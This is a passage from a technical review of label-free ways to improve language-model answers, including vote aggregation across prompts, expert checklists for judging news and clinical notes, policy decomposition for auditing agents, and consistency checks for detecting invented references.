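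$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.12}{0.08}} = \sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$$

and the first source must be right 80% of the time. The same steps return 0.4 and 0.2 for the other two. The square root leaves the sign open, because three sources that are usually wrong would agree just as often, so the method has to assume that most sources beat guessing.

Estimates from real data are less precise. With 1,000 examples, the standard error of each product is about 0.03, which is large compared with 0.08. An error of that size in $E_{23}$ alone could put the first source's estimated accuracy anywhere from 75% to 89%.

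Knowing how accurate each source is may improve the combined answer only slightly. Suppose three sources make independent errors and are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time. Log-odds weights give them votes of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41, so the first outweighs the other two together and the combined answer is right 80% of the time. A majority vote would be right 78.8% of the time.

### When the sources copy one another

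The derivation fails badly when its independence assumption does. Suppose the first source is still right 80% of the time and the second 70%, but the third simply repeats the second. Then $E_{12}$ and $E_{13}$ are both 0.24, and $E_{23}$ is 1. The formula now gives

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.24}{1}} = 0.24, \qquad a_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 1}{0.24}} = 1$$

The formula rates the best source as 62% accurate and the two copies as perfect. Partial copying causes similar errors. If the third source repeats the second on half the inputs and is independent on the rest, the formula rates the pair at 88% and the best source at 66%. The resulting vote is right about 76% of the time, which is worse than using the best source alone.

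Different prompts to the same model share some of their errors, because the model has the same gaps in its knowledge whichever prompt it receives. When Arora and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, both prompts led to wrong answers on about 40% of the inputs where at least one did. If the two prompts' errors were independent and each prompt were right 60% of the time, this figure would be only 25%.

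To correct for this, Ask Me Anything checks which chains depend on each other before it estimates their accuracy. It inverts the covariance matrix, which records how the votes vary together. If the true answer were among the variables, the inverse would have a zero for every pair of chains that are independent given everything else. Because the true answer is hidden, its influence spreads across the inverse in a simple pattern. An algorithm can separate this pattern from the few large entries left by chains that depend on each other directly, and the label model then accounts for that dependence.

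In practice the correction is modest. Five chains form ten pairs, but the program passes only the strongest link to the label model, or none when the matrix is too dense to interpret. On RTE that one link raised accuracy from 65.1% to 75.1%. Over the nine tasks where the program found a link, the average gain was 2.2 points, and RTE accounted for about half of the total gain. The matrix was too dense for Winograd and AG News, so the label model defaulted to independence, possibly on the tasks where that assumption was least safe.

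*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that methods that assume judges are independent can keep making errors no matter how many judges are added. In the clearest case, each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, but the judges tend to agree with each other on one class of inputs and not on the other. Their agreement therefore reveals the class, but a method that looks only at individual accuracies gets no information from them. The paper also tests models of dependence on the verdicts of six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and these did better than the classical methods on three datasets.

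Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model what the judges have in common, such as a bias toward long answers. Like the 2022 method, *CARE* splits the inverse covariance matrix into two parts, but it then looks for several hidden causes instead of one. It cut errors by up to 26.8% in tests on 12 benchmarks. Someone still has to decide which hidden cause is quality and which is bias. For continuous scores, Zhao and colleagues choose the strongest one by default, and they suggest using a small set of human ratings where that may be wrong. Agreement alone isn't enough to decide, because it can't distinguish a mistake that every source makes from the truth.

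### Correcting a prediction from its neighbours

More signals don't have to come from more prompts. Guha, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Embroid*, get them from similar examples, which is one way of using consistency across a whole dataset. Suppose a model has sorted thousands of contract clauses by whether they give a right to audit. For each clause, the method:

1. finds the most similar clauses using an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists;
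2. averages the language model's answers on those neighbours, and records a "yes" if the average is above the model's average for the whole dataset and a "no" if it is below;
3. repeats this with two or three embedding models;
4. combines the neighbours' votes with the original answer, using the three-source formula above to estimate how reliable each one is.

Comparing with the overall average removes some of the model's bias towards one answer word. If a model answers "yes" for 90% of all clauses, a "yes" for eight neighbours out of ten counts as a "no", because 80% is below that average.

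Guha and colleagues tested Embroid with six language models on up to 95 yes-or-no tasks from law, science and general text. It raised the F1 score of GPT-JT, a version of GPT-J trained on instructions, by an average of 7.3 points, and improved it in 89% of trials. GPT-3.5, tested on only 12 tasks, gained 4.9 points. With three prompts to GPT-3.5, the average F1 was 81.4 for a majority vote, 84.7 for Ask Me Anything and 86.0 for Embroid. On ten tasks, Embroid also added 5.3 points to chain-of-thought prompting, so the two methods help in partly different ways.

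This gain needs no labels beyond the few in the prompt, but some of it comes from the embedding models' knowledge of which texts belong together, not from the language model's latent knowledge. On law tasks, embeddings trained on legal text beat general ones 77% of the time. The researchers also chose tasks where similarity was likely to be informative. The formula treats the neighbours' votes as independent of the original answer, although the same model and prompt produced them all. If the model misjudges every clause of a certain type, and the neighbours are also of that type, their votes will reinforce the mistake.

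### Whether the gain survives in newer models

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested voting across different prompts on gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, using 50 olympiad-level maths problems. With one prompt, eight attempts per problem and a confidence-weighted vote solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs. Three mixtures of that prompt with others, which told the model to try small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first, solved 40, 40 and 38 in one run each. Nitarach concludes that prompt diversity makes performance worse. Single runs can't show that, because scores with the unchanged prompt varied with a standard deviation of 1.7, but a large benefit from mixing prompts is unlikely.

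Random sampling already makes the attempts differ, and the new prompts were no better than the original, with average scores of 36 to 39 when used alone. Both facts probably limit how much the mixtures can help. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) found that combining two prompts helps mainly on questions where both do moderately well, and less where one does much better than the other.

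Reasoning also changes what a vote can correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning made the models more accurate but made their remaining errors more alike. On a set of hard science questions, the chance that two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B would match rose from 65% to 77%, and it rose in all ten such comparisons. On school and competition maths, going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. The gain was smaller for reasoning models because they had fewer errors left to correct, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

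Althoubi tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in the vote, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, even a plain majority vote lowers accuracy on most hard science problems. For example, if a model is right on 30% of its attempts at a problem and usually gives the same wrong answer otherwise, adding more votes makes that wrong answer nearly certain to win.

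These experiments concern different strategies or repeated samples, and none includes the step that gave Ask Me Anything most of its gain, which was rewriting an awkward instruction as an ordinary question. The small benefit for T0 and the shrinking effect of task demands suggest that large instruction-trained models would gain little from this rewriting, while some small ones might still gain a lot.

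Label models are still used where the sources examine different evidence. *SALUS* (2026) uses one to find faulty answers in benchmarks for translating plain-language questions into database queries. Its sources check what a query returns, how it is built and whether it matches the question's intent, so they should be less likely to fail together than several wordings of one prompt.

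## Expert checklists for judging news articles and clinical notes

A checklist for judging news can also draw on different evidence, with one question about an article's sources and another about its headline. Fact-checkers already look for *credibility signals*, small pieces of evidence such as loaded language or a missing source, and weigh them together.

Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, reviewed 175 papers on automating this work. They describe detecting the signals and then combining them into a score. They expect this approach to cope better with new topics and be easier to explain than a system that directly labels articles true or false. Each of the more complex signals used to need its own classifier and labelled examples. A language model can answer all the checklist questions without that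 training.

### Nineteen questions about a news article

Leite and colleagues call their method PASTEL. It works in four steps:

1. The model gets an article's title and full text with one question, such as "Does this article make claims about correlation and causation?" It may answer yes, no or unsure.
2. This happens nineteen times, each time in a fresh prompt, so the model can't see its earlier answers.
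3. "Yes" counts as a vote that the article is false, "no" as a vote that it is true, and "unsure" as an abstention.
4. A label model weighs the votes and combines them into a verdict, without seeing which articles are false.

The direct prompt uses the same template but asks only whether the article contains misinformation, and allows only yes or no. In both conditions the model answers at once, without written reasoning. The table also includes BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller language models that Leite and colleagues trained on labelled articles from each collection:

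| F1 score | PolitiFact (politics) | FakeNewsAMT (politics) | GossipCop (celebrities) | Celebrity (celebrities) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| PASTEL | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| BERT, with labels | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa, with labels | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

PASTEL beat direct prompting on all four collections and matched BERT's average, but RoBERTa scored much higher. Direct prompting was a weak baseline, and its 0.45 on Celebrity is below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

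RoBERTa's lead depends on having training labels from the collection it is tested on. When Leite and colleagues trained it on one collection and tested it on another, its average score fell to about 0.46. Trained on PolitiFact and tested on Celebrity, it scored 0.34, roughly what it would get by calling every article false. PASTEL also needs a set of articles to estimate its weights, but it still averaged about 0.75 when those weights were applied to other collections. Direct prompting uses no training articles, so its score stays at 0.57, which is still above RoBERTa's average across collections.

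### Which questions matter, and which articles get through

Twelve of the nineteen signals had a statistically significant link to falsehood in all four collections. The six strongest were missing documents, missing experts, missing evidence, sensational presentation, a headline that doesn't match the text, and a lack of coverage by reputable outlets. Some signals indicated falsehood in only one field, such as polarising language in politics and the author's personal opinions in celebrity news.

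No single question had much effect on the final score. Leaving out the most useful one, about missing documents, lowered F1 by 1.1% on average. Leaving out the question about missing evidence raised F1 by 0.4%, even though that signal is one of the six strongest. This is probably because the questions about documents and experts capture much of the same information.

On average, PASTEL missed 32.8% of the false articles and wrongly flagged 10.8% of the true ones. In GossipCop, where about 22% of the articles are false, it missed 49.3% of the false articles and wrongly flagged 13.2% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 such articles, PASTEL would catch about 114 of the 224 false ones and wrongly flag about 102 true ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be wrong.

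The false articles that PASTEL caught averaged 7.57 "yes" answers, while the ones it missed averaged 0.91. Some difference is inevitable because every "yes" counts against an article, but 0.91 is strikingly low. In the missed articles, the model almost never found a lack of evidence, a lack of experts or an emotional tone. Changing the weights wouldn't help catch a false article that reads like ordinary news, because there are few or no "yes" answers to weight.

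The weights matter for the other articles because a plain majority vote needs ten "yes" answers out of nineteen, so it would miss many of the articles that PASTEL catches with seven or eight. A much simpler rule, such as flagging any article with at least three "yes" answers, might also work well, but Leite and colleagues don't report one.

### What the experts contribute

PASTEL uses no labelled articles, but the people who designed its questions supplied much of the information that labels would otherwise provide. Choosing nineteen signals, mostly from a catalogue of hundreds, requires a good idea of what false articles look like. Every "yes" also counts against the article, so the label model doesn't have to learn whether a missing citation is a good or bad sign.

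Leite and colleagues didn't test a direct prompt containing the whole checklist, which would help separate the expertise in the checklist from the model's own knowledge. They also didn't check whether direct prompting failed because the model favoured one answer. If so, a better cut-off might recover much of the lost performance, as calibration did for GPT-J.

Their comparison with a fine-tuned Llama 2 doesn't show how much labels could add either. The fine-tuned model scored only 0.43 on Celebrity, where BERT reached 0.79 with the same labels and a tiny fraction of the parameters. Training evidently went badly on that collection, so the model's average of 0.67 is a poor guide to what Llama 2 can do with labels.

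One of the nineteen questions, whether other reputable outlets reported the story, differs from the rest because the model can't learn the answer from the article or look it up. It has to rely on what it retained from training or on how plausible the story seems, much as it would if asked whether the story is true. This signal fired in 78% of the false articles that PASTEL caught, more than any other signal, and in 38% of those it missed. So part of PASTEL's success may come from asking in a different way whether the story is true, rather than from breaking the judgement into easier parts.

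### A shorter checklist with the model as aggregator

*PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) uses a checklist of six persuasion strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying a problem. The model first decides whether a text uses each strategy and explains each answer. It then gets the text again with its own analysis and decides whether the text is disinformation. The model combines the answers itself, so the method needs neither labels nor a label model.

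This improved F1 by an average of 15% in relative terms over existing ways of prompting for a verdict, across five models and five collections of articles and posts. Two of the collections contain only articles from 2024 or later, after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them. The models included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which are now well behind the best available.

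Modzelewski and colleagues also tested how to ask the six questions, using news articles in which people had already marked the strategies. These are averages over the five models:

| Way of asking | F1 for finding the strategies |
|---|---|
| One prompt with only the names of the strategies | 0.664 |
| Six separate prompts with expert definitions | 0.689 |
| One prompt with all the expert definitions | 0.722 |

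Adding the experts' definitions of each strategy to the single prompt helped the models. Splitting the checklist into six prompts, as PASTEL does, did not help further and may have done some harm, perhaps because the model could no longer compare similar strategies. Scores varied between models by about 0.04, so the difference between one prompt and six is uncertain.

### Newer models without a checklist

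Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave articles from GossipCop to four much stronger models and asked each for a verdict, a credibility score and a one-sentence reason. DeepSeek-V3.2 identified 51.3% of 347 sampled false celebrity stories as fake. It also wrongly called 17.5% of true celebrity stories fake, compared with 7.4% of true stories about subjects such as politics and crime.

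PASTEL with Llama 2 had similar results on the same collection, catching 50.7% of false articles and flagging 13.2% of true ones. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but DeepSeek seems to do about as well with one question as Llama 2 did with nineteen. Both missed about half of the false stories. Neither could look anything up, and the text of a celebrity story often doesn't show whether it was invented. Lai didn't test DeepSeek with a checklist, so one could still help.

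Among the other models, GPT-5.2 called 20.9% of the true celebrity stories fake, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely made this mistake. DeepSeek is the only model for which Lai measured how many false stories it caught, so Claude and Gemini may just be less likely to call any story fake, whether true or false.

Adding a little expert context to the direct prompt can matter as much as using a better model. When Lai told DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker for entertainment news, the model corrected 77 of 155 false accusations while still catching as many false stories. The same instruction did not help GPT-5.2, which corrected 3 of 33 errors in a small test but made 7 new ones.

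A sensational style doesn't explain these false accusations, because when Lai had 50 true celebrity stories rewritten in the sober style of hard news, GPT-5.2 called 16 of them fake, up from 11. When GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek gave reasons for 85 false accusations, the most common was that nobody can verify claims about private lives, followed by a general distrust of celebrity news. PASTEL's checklist also includes questions about unverified claims and low-credibility sources, so it could build the same prejudice into a verdict, although it would at least show which answers led to that verdict.

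### Doctors' questions about hospital notes

Hospitals often predict risks with simple linear models because a doctor can see how much each factor counts. Many of these factors appear only in free-text notes. *CHiLL* (McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues, 2023) extracts them with Flan-T5-XXL, an open model from Google that can run on a hospital's own hardware.

The model reads the notes in up to four chunks and answers a yes/no question about each. The signal is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

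If the chunks give different values, the method keeps the highest, since one mention of kidney disease is enough. A linear model then combines the signals. Unlike PASTEL's label model, it learns its weights from patients whose outcomes are known.

Three of the tasks were to predict a patient's medical conditions, return to hospital within 30 days, and death in hospital. Ten questions were about the ten most common diagnoses, and two more were about whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. The fourth task was to identify twelve findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, from written reports on chest X-rays. A radiologist on the team wrote 105 questions for it, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?"

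| AUROC | Conditions | Readmission | Death | X-ray findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, no labels | 0.711 | 0.579 | 0.816 | 0.800 |
| Answers to questions, linear model | 0.719 | 0.626 | 0.806 | 0.889 |
| Recorded diagnoses, linear model | 0.798 | 0.645 | 0.697 | – |
| 100 common words, linear model | 0.697 | 0.613 | 0.787 | 0.881 |
| 30,000 words, linear model | 0.830 | 0.694 | 0.872 | 0.952 |

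The question-based method clearly beat direct prompting on readmission and X-ray findings but not on the other two tasks, even though it used labels and direct prompting did not. Compared with the diagnoses in the hospital's records, the model's answers predicted readmission slightly worse and death much better. The question about life-threatening illness helps explain the result on death, because adding it and one other question raised that score from 0.752 to 0.806.

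A linear model using only how often 100 common words appeared scored within 0.02 of the questions on every task, which is inside the margin of error. With 30,000 words, it beat the questions on every task. McInerney and colleagues point out that the X-ray task favours word counts, because a program produced its labels from the same reports, which often name the finding outright. That doesn't apply to readmission or death, where the 30,000-word model also did best.

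The labels also explain part of the gain on X-rays. When McInerney and colleagues asked the model directly whether a report fell under "no finding", its AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. It ranked normal reports below abnormal ones, so reversing its answers would have given 0.77. Unlike direct prompting, a linear model trained on labels can correct such a reversal. This category accounts for about half of the average gap between the two methods over the twelve findings. For fractures, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue, direct prompting did better than the questions.

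The probabilities show how confident the language model was in each answer. When the linear model received only "yes" or "no" instead, its AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the task.

### Letting a model write the questions

If experts supply much of the gain, a checklist that a model writes should do less well than one that experts write. *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction* (Urrutia, Buc and Barriere, 2023) allows that comparison. Its two tasks were spotting incoherent answers that Chilean fourth-graders gave to maths questions and deciding whether a scientific abstract belonged in a review of farming and climate change.

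The researchers showed ChatGPT 21 examples from each task and had it write five yes/no questions about each example. After merging similar questions by hand, they had 10 for the maths answers and 13 for the abstracts. ChatGPT answered these for a tenth of the training examples, and a BERT model with about a thousandth as many parameters learned to imitate the answers. Because BERT reads the question as well as the text, it can answer questions it hasn't seen in training, and they expanded the lists to 66 and 109 questions, some written by people. A decision tree that asks at most five questions before giving a verdict then learned from labels how to combine the answers.

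| F1 score (%) | Incoherent maths answers | Relevant abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, direct prompting | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| ChatGPT, best prompt with worked examples | 62.2 | 62.7 |
| Decision tree on the yes/no answers | 55.6 | 62.3 |
| Decision tree on hand-made expert rules | 73.8 | 65.0 |
| Decision tree on both | 78.1 | 67.8 |

The tree built on yes/no answers did far better than direct prompting, but no better than ChatGPT with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The expert rules, which look for features such as very short answers or particular word patterns, did better on both tasks and account for most of the best score on the maths answers. Adding the yes/no answers to these rules raised scores by about 3 to 4 points.

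Errors in the answers also limit how well the tree can perform. An expert checked 100 answers about the abstracts and found that ChatGPT got 78% right and the small BERT model 68%. Using the small model means the method takes little compute to run, but it gives the tree less accurate answers than ChatGPT would.

### Rules that a weighted sum can't express

In all these checklists, each "yes" is treated as evidence in one direction, but many written rules don't work like that. For example, a company might require its customer-service agent to hand a conversation to a human when the customer has raised the same unsolved problem at least three times. An auditor has to decide whether the agent acted correctly, and the agent can err either by failing to hand over or by doing so too early.

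Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested this with 286 conversations:

| | Agent handed over | Agent did not hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Handover needed | correct (74) | incorrect (69) |
| Handover not needed | incorrect (70) | correct (73) |

Let $a$ be 1 if a handover was needed and $b$ be 1 if it happened. Knowing only $a$ or only $b$ is almost useless, because about half of the conversations in each row and each column are correct. Adding them with weights doesn't solve the problem either. If a score above $t$ means "correct", the four cells require

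$$0 > t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 > t, \qquad w_1 < t, \qquad w_2 < t$$

Adding the last two gives $w_1 + w_2 < 2t$. Since $t$ is negative, $2t$ is less than $t$, which contradicts the second condition. A weighted sum can therefore get at most three cells right, for an accuracy of 76%, even if the model answers both questions perfectly.

SCOPE combines the answers with program code instead, and here the code only has to check whether $a$ equals $b$. The code can also select the text that the model sees for each question. The model sees the whole conversation when asked whether a handover was needed, but only the agent's last reply when asked whether it happened. The code also handles anything that requires exact counting, such as a word limit, without using the model.

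SCOPE starts with the whole policy as a single question and turns it into a set of questions and code over several rounds. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, looks at the errors and rewords questions, splits them or changes the code. It also invents cases on which the program may depart from the policy. In one, a customer wanted a refund for a missing blender and then discovered that somebody had signed for it. The policy doesn't count a message with new information as a repeated complaint, but the program's question had narrowed this exception, so the program counted three complaints instead of two.

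Mazza and Levi compared SCOPE with CheckEval, a plain checklist that scores each case by its share of "yes" answers. CheckEval works only for tasks with two possible verdicts, of which there were two. The second was to check whether a research agent's plan met three conditions. None of the models in this table used written reasoning:

| Accuracy | Direct prompting | Plain checklist | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
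| Handover, GPT-5.4 nano | 56% | 58% | 82% |
| Handover, GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 66% | 89% |
| Handover, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 70% | 95% |
| Plan, GPT-5.4 nano | 59% | 54% | 87% |
| Plan, GPT-5.4 mini | 65% | 82% | 93% |
| Plan, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 93% | 93% |

For the handover rule, the plain checklist was barely better than direct prompting and stayed below 76% with every model. With the two stronger models, it did well on the plans. A valid plan has to meet every condition, so more "yes" answers mean a better plan.

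### Where the advantage disappears

The direct prompts in that table are the policy as written. Mazza and Levi also used two programs that automatically improve the wording of a single prompt, with the same labelled examples that SCOPE started from. Averaged over all four tasks, SCOPE beat the better of the two resulting prompts by 20 points with GPT-5.4 nano, 11.5 with GPT-5.4 mini and only 3 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On one task, Gemini did so well with a single question that SCOPE's search did not split the policy.

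Written reasoning also makes up for much of the difference. GPT-5.5, reasoning at high effort with the whole policy in one prompt, averaged 88.5% over the four tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 86.5%. GPT-5.4 nano reached 83% with SCOPE, compared with 53% when prompted directly. Decomposition therefore brings a weak model close to a strong one that reasons. Mazza and Levi didn't give the reasoning models a decomposed policy, so it is unclear whether decomposition would improve them too.

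Little of SCOPE's gain can be attributed to the small model's latent knowledge. The small model must be able to answer the questions, but a much stronger model wrote them, wrote the code that combines the answers, and labelled the invented cases. People also labelled 39 to 103 examples for each task. Removing the invented cases lowered accuracy by about 4 to 6 points on three tasks and made no difference on the handover task.

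Cost and consistency are better reasons to split a policy into questions when a strong model can already apply it. Mazza and Levi estimate that running the questions on an inexpensive model costs 9 to 47 times less than using Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested consistency by running one task five times, asking models to work out which items on a screen a user meant. GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 37% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Two open models running SCOPE's questions without reasoning did so on 5% to 7%.

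### Answers that people can check

A checklist also gives people something to inspect. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that shows the reader five signals about an article, including its persuasion techniques and whether a machine probably wrote it. The tool also marks the passages that triggered the signals. Readers can use the signals like a nutrition label to form their own judgement. Srba and colleagues cite a study in which accurate signals of this kind made people better at detecting misinformation, even when other people's opinions influenced them.

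In medicine, McInerney and colleagues compared the weights of their linear model with a radiologist's judgment. Before seeing any results, the radiologist had marked which of the 105 questions should count towards each of the twelve findings. If the model had learned the same connections, those questions would have the highest weights. Agreement, measured as AUROC, averaged 0.67. It ranged from a perfect 1.00 for an enlarged outline of the heart and surrounding area to 0.29 for cloudy areas in the lung. The radiologist had marked the model's highest-weighted question for only five of the twelve findings.

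Some of the disagreements were informative. Signs of air around the lung counted as evidence against collapsed lung tissue, although such air can cause the collapse. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who spot the air, which is an emergency, often don't mention the collapse. In another case, the model predicted fluid in a patient's lungs, contradicting the label. The radiologist looked at the answers behind the prediction, reread the report, and concluded that the label was wrong.

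An understandable list of reasons can still mislead, because the model may not be answering the questions their writer intended. A correct answer can also explain nothing. For example, "Is the patient at risk of death?" would help to predict death in hospital, but it only restates the target task, and a doctor would still want to know why the model answered yes. McInerney and colleagues therefore recommend questions whose answers a doctor can check against the record, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart.

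## Detecting invented references by asking who wrote them

Language models asked for sources sometimes list books and articles that don't exist. In 2023, a US judge sanctioned two New York lawyers whose legal brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Researchers call such inventions *hallucinations*.

Asking a model "Who wrote it?" helps determine whether a reference is real, which is the target task, and may make an expert's checklist unnecessary. A model that learned about a real paper in training has often learned its authors too, and will name the same people each time. An invented paper has no authors to recall, so the names will probably change between attempts.

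Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this idea, which they took from police interviews, in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* Detectives question witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun, because details make it easier to tell whether the accounts agree.

### Direct and indirect questions

A *direct query* asks the model whether a reference exists. Agrawal and colleagues collected ten answers to each query and used the share of "yes" answers as the signal. They tried three wordings. One asks only whether the reference exists, another adds that a language model produced it, and the longest also shows other references for comparison.

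An *indirect query* asks for the authors instead. It has two steps:

1. The model gets the title and lists the authors. It does this in three separate sessions, so no answer can influence another.
2. The same model compares the lists in pairs and estimates how much the names overlap, from 0% to 100%. The average is the signal. A reply without a list of authors counts as no overlap.

One example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model says yes when asked whether a paper with this title exists. When asked who wrote it, the model names Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. In a further answer, it lists four other people, starting with Mark Braverman. The lists have no names in common, so the title scores 0 and is probably invented.

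Like the disagreement between direct and split answers to multi-step questions, this signal needs no fitted classifier. It also uses a single question instead of a fixed list of follow-ups.

To test the method, Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and asked each of six models to list five existing references per topic, which gave 1,000 titles per model. They searched the web for each exact title and counted it as invented if the search found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with all 100 labels, and the other three each agreed with 99.

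Some labels are still odd. "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" was labeled real because the search matched a news headline with similar words. Another title was labeled invented although a manual search found a work with exactly that name.

### How well agreement works

In 2023, GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, ChatGPT 59.6% and Llama 2 70B 66.2%.

For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, the indirect query separated real titles from invented ones better than any direct query. For GPT-4, the plainest direct query (AUROC 0.887) did about as well as the indirect query (0.878). Averaging the direct and indirect scores gave the best result for every model. None of the methods worked well for the two smaller Llama models, and for those a direct query beat the indirect one.

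The scores that Agrawal and colleagues list for 120 sample titles show what this means in practice. Suppose we keep a title only if its author lists overlap by at least half:

| | Real titles kept | Invented titles kept |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| GPT-4 | 21 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

At these rates, filtering GPT-4's 1,000 titles would keep about 372 of the 532 real ones and 47 of the 468 invented ones. The invented share would fall from 47% to about 11%, but the filter would also remove nearly a third of the real references. The samples are small, so these figures are rough.

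Extra computation doesn't explain why the indirect query worked better for ChatGPT. The indirect query used about 580 tokens per title, while the direct query with comparison references used almost twice as many and did worse. The person who wrote the question also contributed little, since "Who wrote this?" contains no information about which titles are real.

### Asking a model how sure it is

The direct queries build on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) studied two ways for a model to assess itself.

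*P(True)* is the probability a model gives to one of its own answers being correct. After answering a question, the model gets the question and its answer as input and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability of "True" is the signal. Agrawal and colleagues estimated much the same thing by counting repeated yes-or-no answers, which also works when a model's probabilities are unavailable.

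Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) improved on short-answer tasks when the prompt also included five answers the model had given to the same question. This adds some of the evidence used in consistency checks to a direct question, because the prompt shows whether the model's answers agree.

*P(IK)*, for "I know", is the probability that a model will answer a question correctly, estimated from the question alone. A model must be trained to estimate it. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". A small extra output on the model learned to predict these labels.

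For a model with 52 billion parameters, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. The same predictor scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on completing stories, so P(IK) carries over only partly to new tasks. Its probabilities on those tasks were often far too low or too high, even when it ranked questions well. Training on stories and other tasks as well raised the story score to 0.853.

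P(IK) could also reflect which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two similarly able models with different training data and found that each predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's. So P(IK) seems to contain at least some information about the particular model.

An indirect query needs no such training. If a model names the same authors in three separate sessions, it has probably learned them, so repeating the query replaces the trained predictor. But this works only if consistent answers are usually correct.

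### Consistent mistakes and forgotten authors

GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. In all three sessions, it named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the famous textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. The invented title got a high score because it was similar enough to the textbook's title that GPT-4 gave the same authors each time.

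The method also rejects real works when the model has learned the title but not the authors. ChatGPT correctly listed *Advanced Logic Synthesis* and the *Handbook of Imaging Materials*, but its author lists for both scored 0. Agrawal and colleagues consider this the less serious error, because losing a real reference usually harms a reader less than trusting an invented one.

Models may often not know who wrote a paper. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models and found that they got authors wrong more often than any other part of a reference. When Qwen2.5-32B listed 15 references at a time, it got 40.2% of the titles right but only 13.1% of the authors. A model can consistently name the same wrong authors, so these figures don't directly predict agreement scores. Still, asking a small model who wrote a paper is a demanding test of whether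 it knows the paper.

Consistent mistakes are a broader problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at trivia and science questions where a model gave the same wrong answer in its main reply and in all 15 further samples. For four models, they compared how well different signals detected these errors and errors that varied between samples:

| AUROC | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
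|---|---|---|
| Agreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Agreement scores low partly because these errors were selected for perfect agreement. Correct answers sometimes vary, so agreement can hardly rank the errors lower. The result for P(True) is more informative. Asking directly still detected some repeated errors, which may help explain why combining direct and indirect queries worked best for references.

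Larger models made fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but about as many that stayed the same, so consistency checks may become less useful as models improve. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) likewise found, across 16 models, that detection scores tracked how consistent an answer was more closely than whether it was correct.

A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently gave the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model's hidden states, which improved detection of repeated errors for all four models.

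### Faulty generation or missing knowledge

Agrawal and colleagues argue that if a model can tell that a title is invented, its training has already given it useful information, and the invented references may come from how it generates text. Better generation procedures could then reduce hallucinations without retraining.

Their experiment supports only part of this. A model that recognises an invented title can leave it out, but still lacks a real one to replace it, so this knowledge helps it abstain but not answer. The prompt asked for five existing references on each topic, so a model that knew only three had to invent two or give a shorter list.

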